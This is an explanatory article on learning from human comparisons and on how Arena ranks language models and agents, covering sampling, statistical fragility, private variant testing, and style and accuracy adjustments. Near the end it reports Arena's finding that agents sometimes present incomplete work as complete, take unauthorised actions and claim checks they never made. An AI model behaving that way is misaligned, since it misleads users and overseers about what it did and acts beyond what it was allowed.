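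Averaged over 30 tasks, this method found better instructions than choosing at random or using a simpler model. When the task was to name the larger of two animals, the recommended instruction produced the right answer 30% of the time at the start, 55% after 60 comparisons and 100% after 120. In a related test, where the aim was to find the best reply to a given prompt, choosing pairs at random instead of by the method's rule made the results much worse.

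The experiments used a simulated user instead of people. It preferred instructions according to their accuracy on a whole set of test questions, whereas a real user sees one reply from each. But in some ways the simulated user was a worse judge than a person, because under the researchers' formula it would prefer a perfect instruction to a useless one only 73% of the time.

### Tests with real people

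Experiments with people are few and small.

| Task | Who gave the judgements | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter backflip | Three laboratory members | 15 flights each | Three different favourite flips |
| Pendulum swing-up | One person | 20 trials per method, in two versions of the task | 10 failures in 40 trials, against 16 without crash reports |
| Matching a target image | One user per search | 50 choices among four images | Outside volunteers preferred the result to those of other methods |
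| Drug candidates | One chemist | 2,200 pairs | 16 of 37 known drugs found |

Menn and colleagues tested their crash-report method on robots. In the first test, each person adjusted two timings of a small quadcopter's backflip, starting from the same values. After two or three crashes each, one person ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. The program evidently followed individual tastes, but this test didn't compare it with another method. In a second test, which did, a pendulum failed to swing up in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports, compared with 8 for ordinary preferential optimisation and 9 for random settings. With a weight attached, the three methods failed 6, 8 and 12 times. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the differences between the first two methods.

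Comparisons suit walking exoskeletons because a wearer can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable but would struggle to score either one. Maegan Tucker and colleagues published two studies of this approach in 2020. According to *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, one of their methods handled up to six settings by searching along one line at a time.

**Images.** In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied users who have a picture in mind that they can't fully describe. The user began with an image that resembled the target. In each of 50 rounds, a program called MultiBO showed four variations and the user picked the closest. MultiBO fitted a Gaussian process to these choices and used it to select the next four.

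Thirty volunteers then judged which methods came closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. Its win rate was 32% when an automatic measure of image similarity made the choices, and an earlier method that also used a person's choices had a win rate of 16%. The volunteers judged only the finished images, so the study doesn't show how well thirty different people could steer a search. The users also had a real target image to match, and somebody working from a childhood memory may choose less consistently.

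**Drug candidates.** Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, had a chemist compare molecules from a library of 100,000. A good drug must bind to its target protein and have other suitable properties, such as its size and how long it stays in the body. The chemist's comparisons taught the program how to balance these. The chemist gave 2,200 answers in about ten hours, or 16 seconds each.

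The researchers hid known drugs in the library and counted how many the program found after testing 6% of the molecules. For EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, it found about 42% of the 37 known drugs, compared with 22% for the best search that considered only binding. For DRD2, a target in the brain, it found over 60% (the paper gives both 37 of 58 and 36 of 57). The EGFR results come from two runs and the DRD2 result from one.

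This is good evidence that binding alone is a poor guide. It is weaker evidence that the comparisons are useful, because the experiment didn't test having the chemist write down a formula for the desired properties, which might have taken much less than ten hours. The program also picked its pairs at random from the most promising molecules, so the result doesn't show how much a clever rule for choosing questions would help.

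### Several candidates at once, or more pairs?

Rajagopalan and colleagues come closest to testing whether people should see more than two candidates per round. They ran their image search for 50 rounds with different numbers of images and measured the distance between the final image and the target:

| Images per round | Distance from target (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
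| 6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

Having people choose among four images worked much better than having them choose between two, and six hardly improved on four. Ten were worse, which the researchers attribute to people choosing less reliably when they have too many options.

However, the comparison favours groups of four because it fixes the number of rounds. In 50 rounds, the user saw 200 images in groups of four but only 100 in pairs. If the user had instead compared each new image with the current favourite, 200 images would have produced about 200 answers, and the program could have used each one to improve its choice of the next image.

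Which format is faster depends mainly on the wait between rounds. Suppose the user waits *w* seconds for new images and spends *t* seconds looking at each one. Picking the best of four gives at most 2 bits in *w* + 4*t* seconds. Comparing one new image with the favourite gives at most 1 bit in *w* + *t* seconds. The choice among four gives more information per second if

$$\frac{2}{w + 4t} > \frac{1}{w + t}, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 2t$$

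If a person spends 3 seconds on each image and waits 20 seconds between questions, choosing from four images gives up to 3.8 bits of information a minute, and choosing from two gives up to 2.6. With no wait, pairs are faster, giving up to 20 bits a minute compared with 10 for four images.

A full ranking of the four gives up to 4.6 bits for the same viewing time. With a 20-second wait, it is clearly ahead, at up to 8.6 bits a minute if sorting takes no time. Without a wait, it loses its lead over pairs if sorting the images takes even 2 seconds. Some of the bits are also less useful, because the order of the two worst images rarely changes which setting a Bayesian search recommends. ZO-RankSGD, however, can use that order to estimate which direction leads to better images.

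The simulations favour rankings more strongly, but a simulated user can rank ten candidates as easily as two. Tang and colleagues, whose method depends on rankings, do not settle how many candidates to show when human effort is taken into account. In their image experiment, they ranked the images themselves, and they report examples of better pictures but no measurements.

For images that take a while to generate, about four per round is therefore a sensible choice, and ranking them is worth trying if users can do it quickly. But people experience flights and exoskeleton gaits one after another, and ranking four from memory is hard, so comparing each new one with the current favourite makes more sense. Researchers could test which format works better for images by giving people half an hour with each, then letting them choose between the two final images without knowing which format produced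 which.

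## Do public votes pick out the best model?

Public leaderboards use comparisons to rank finished language models, and millions of visitors vote. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. AI developers use its rankings to judge their models and design new ones.

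Whether the top-ranked model is the best one depends on three conditions. The ranking must be statistically stable, so that another batch of votes would produce the same winner. The voters and their prompts must resemble the people and tasks the model is meant for. And voters must prefer the reply that is actually better. Most criticisms of Arena mainly concern one of these conditions.

### From a prompt to the leaderboard

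On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models reply side by side. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons to vote that the left reply is better, the right reply is better, they tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear straight after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count.

A program picks the two models for each battle, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the rules. Each publicly available model usually has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

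Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters for heavily repeated prompts (about 10% of votes), for prompts meant to make a model reveal its name (under 4%), and for users whose voting looks arbitrary.

The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a tie counts as half a win for each side. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a vote of "both are bad", which can at most count as a tie. Since July 2025 Arena has given more weight to battles between models that appear less often.

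Since May 2026 some votes have come from ordinary chats, because Arena turns 10% of its one-to-one conversations into battles. Arena found two biases in these votes. People favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j + \beta z)$$

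Here *z* describes the battle. For the second bias, *z* could be 1 if only model *i* comes from the company in the earlier conversation, −1 if only model *j* does, and 0 otherwise. The program learns β along with the scores, so the advantage is included in β rather than in the score of the model that benefited.

### What a lead in points means

Arena shows its scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one:

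$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Share of decided votes the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

A gap of 1 between latent scores, as in the example of the two replies about South Africa, equals about 174 points. (If three votes in ten are ties and count as half-wins, a 20-point lead corresponds to 54% of decided votes instead of 53%.)

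A 20-point lead can therefore span several places on the leaderboard while making little difference to a user, who would still prefer the lower-ranked model's reply 47 times in 100. Arena would need about 2,400 decided votes from direct battles between two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point lead, and about 38,000 for a 5-point lead.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval. In a worked example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the company's open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Since November 2025 Arena has also published two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. To get the best position, one counts the models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval and adds one. For the worst position, one counts every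 other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval and again adds one. With three invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,494 | 1,488–1,500 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,480 | 1,471–1,489 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied by that rule because both could be second, even though A's interval lies entirely above C's. The intervals are a better guide than the rank spreads for choosing between two particular models.

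### What the votes are used for

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some parts of the site have no voting.

The votes now have uses beyond ranking models. Arena used over 5 million of them to build a router called Max, which sends each prompt to the model it expects to handle that prompt best, so no single model has to be the best at everything. Another 5 million votes helped train image generators, one of which reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because voters on the same site supplied both the training data and the test. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) also announces rankings by reward models, which are trained on users' votes and score a new model before enough people have judged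 it.

Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports annualised revenue of $100 million. Some of Arena's customers also appear in its rankings, which is a reason to want open code and data. Arena partly provides both. The overlap is not evidence that payment changes anybody's score.

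### Two votes that changed the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they had to remove to change the top model. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 older votes, deleting two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

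In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these change the scores most, as they do in a reward model.

| Ranking | Results in the data | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
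| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

This criticism concerns only statistical stability. The basketball row helps put it in proportion, since few people would conclude that basketball games are no guide to which team is better. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and any method that picks a single winner from a tie will be fragile. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. When they used ranks based on confidence intervals, they had to delete 29 votes to bring another model into the top group.

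They suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because experts judged replies to 80 carefully designed questions. It also had only six models, which may have left a wider gap at the top. The share of votes one has to delete depends largely on the size of the lead, so collecting more votes wouldn't raise that share much. It would, however, narrow the intervals and show more clearly whether there is a lead.

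Researchers have also shown that deliberately manipulated votes can change the top of the ranking.

### Private tests

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed 2 million battles and 243 models. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could see all the results and publish only the best. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of several tends to overstate how good the model is.

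To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company with two attempts can exploit that noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average.

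The two sides disagree much more about the effect of many attempts. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objected that such results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. It estimated 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

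A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 decided votes against similar opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is too high by 2.2 standard errors on average, or about 14 points. The error is somewhat smaller if some votes are ties. New votes after the release gradually remove it.

If the variants really differ, the gain can be much larger, and new votes won't remove it. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena thinks it is good that companies can find their best model this way. That is reasonable if the variant voters like most is also the most useful, so this part of the dispute is about whether voters prefer better models.

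Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that public votes pick out the best model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

### Unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The sampling weights in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, partly explain this. New models had a weight of 5 until they had 3,000 votes, the top ten had a weight of 3, and other models had a weight of 1. Arena defended showing the best models more often, saying that this improves the site for users.

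Appearing in more battles narrows the interval around a model's score but doesn't by itself raise the score, and Arena's weights now compensate for uneven sampling. The stronger objection is that a company that runs its own model receives the prompts from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of all the data. Also, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

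To see what such data are worth, they trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different amounts of it:

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a model would gain among human voters. The experiment does suggest that a model can get much better at the kind of prompt people type into Arena without getting better at other things. So unequal sampling, too, mainly affects whether a high score indicates general quality.

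Retiring old models affects how stable the ranking is. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that retired early was therefore scored on a different mix of tasks, and weighting the votes can't make up for comparisons that never took place.

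Arena has accepted some of the recommendations:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Companies get the results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Set a limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no published number |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Favour pairs whose order is most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
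| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. This addresses the luck involved in picking the highest of many scores. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave sampling new and leading models more often as an example of an adjustment, but the later version doesn't mention it.

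### Who votes, and about what

None of these rules makes the voters representative. Arena's visitors choose to come, and Arena describes them as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Singh and colleagues think developers are overrepresented. They also cite a set of 33,000 published conversations in which dozens of questions concern *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, which excluded long documents.

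More votes from the same kind of visitor would narrow the intervals without making the sample more representative. The overall score also combines votes from people with different tastes. Voters' standards have risen over the years too, though this shows mainly in how often they reject both replies.

Separate rankings help with part of the problem. Since November 2025, Arena has had one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and eight for occupational fields such as medicine and law. A hospital can look at the medical ranking instead of the overall one. But Arena categorizes prompts, not voters, so many of the votes on medical questions may come from patients who can't tell whether the answer is right.

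Arena's voters do have one advantage over many hired annotators. They usually judge replies to their own questions, so they know what they wanted to find out.

### Style and factual accuracy

Arena's corrections are some of the best evidence that preference and quality differ. The style adjustment uses the same formula as the correction for position, with *z* now measuring differences in presentation, such as length and formatting. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one formats them more attractively and wins 57% of decided votes. An ordinary fit gives it a 50-point lead. If the same formatting helps other models as much, the adjusted fit attributes the whole lead to style and scores the two models equally.

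By offering this adjustment, Arena concedes that raw votes partly reward presentation. The adjustment can also overcorrect, since a reply may be longer because it contains more useful content. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong, since clear communication is part of a good answer. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted fit the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style had different effects there.

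In July 2026 Arena added an adjustment for factual accuracy. A program takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims in each reply that someone could check on the web. AI systems search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. The reply with the higher average wins a "factuality battle", and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win. One set of scores then has to fit both kinds of result:

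$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

A small penalty also keeps scores from becoming extreme. The default weight *w* is 25%, but users see this ranking only if they select it.

Arena checked over 2 million claims. In ordinary text battles, 87% of claims were true and the average reply contained about five. If errors fell at random, half of all replies with five claims would contain at least one error. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its popularity with voters was positive but weak. As the weight on accuracy rose, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models tended to gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tended to fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

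This adjustment implies a more serious problem with the votes than the one for style does. Voters may have good reasons to like a well-presented answer, but nobody wants to be misinformed, so a vote for a false answer is usually a mistake. Arena says that votes may not reflect accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow.

The accuracy measure also has weaknesses. It uses averages, so a reply with one claim that is almost certainly true scores higher than a reply with ten claims, nine of them true, even if the second is far more useful. A reply with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one. Arena combines this measure with the votes because voters are supposed to mark down empty answers. The choice of 25% is still a judgement about how much accuracy matters, and it can't be derived from the votes or the fact-checks.

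Votes are therefore good evidence of which replies Arena's visitors like, but much weaker evidence of which model is right. When one model leads by only a few points, the votes may not even show which model's replies visitors prefer.

### Ranking agents without comparisons

Arena took a larger step away from comparisons in June 2026, when it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records how the session goes. The effect of model *m* is its average result minus the average over all models:

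$$\text{effect of } m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid m']$$

where *Y* is the result of a session and *M* is the number of models. If users confirm success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 60%, the effect is +10 points.

The first version averaged five measures: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent carried out corrections, how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The first three depend on what users do or say, so Arena dropped side-by-side votes here but kept human judgement, mostly as a kind of rating. Random assignment also reduces an old problem with ratings, because a strict user is as likely to get one model as another.

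Arena soon had to revise two of the measures. The score for corrections covered only what happened after a user had pointed out a mistake, so a model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine did well, while a model that made none got no credit. In September 2026 Arena began to count every turn it could judge. The score for command-line errors had a similar flaw, and in October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. A comparison would probably have avoided this error, since someone who sees both results has no reason to prefer the one that needed nine corrections.

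But comparing long tasks takes a lot of time and money. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models up to 22 November. The top agent, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, needed a median of one hour and $33.11 per task, and the runner-up needed 26 minutes. A comparison would require two such runs, and somebody would have to examine both results. In June, a typical coding session already produced about 1,000 lines of code.

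Looking at the finished work may not be enough either, because Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. In October it introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, to detect unauthorised actions and agents' false reports about their own work. Arena says that even the most advanced models sometimes claim to have made checks they never made. A user who believes such a claim may well mark the task as a success, and might also prefer that agent in a comparison, so both kinds of judgement require a record of what the agent did.

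Arena's change of method suggests that comparing results by eye becomes impractical as tasks get longer, but it doesn't prove that people do it badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, still use head-to-head comparisons to evaluate agents that operate a computer. Arena itself keeps using votes where people can take in the results quickly. In October 2026 it added image comparisons to its agent sessions, and in November it launched a leaderboard for 3D scenes.
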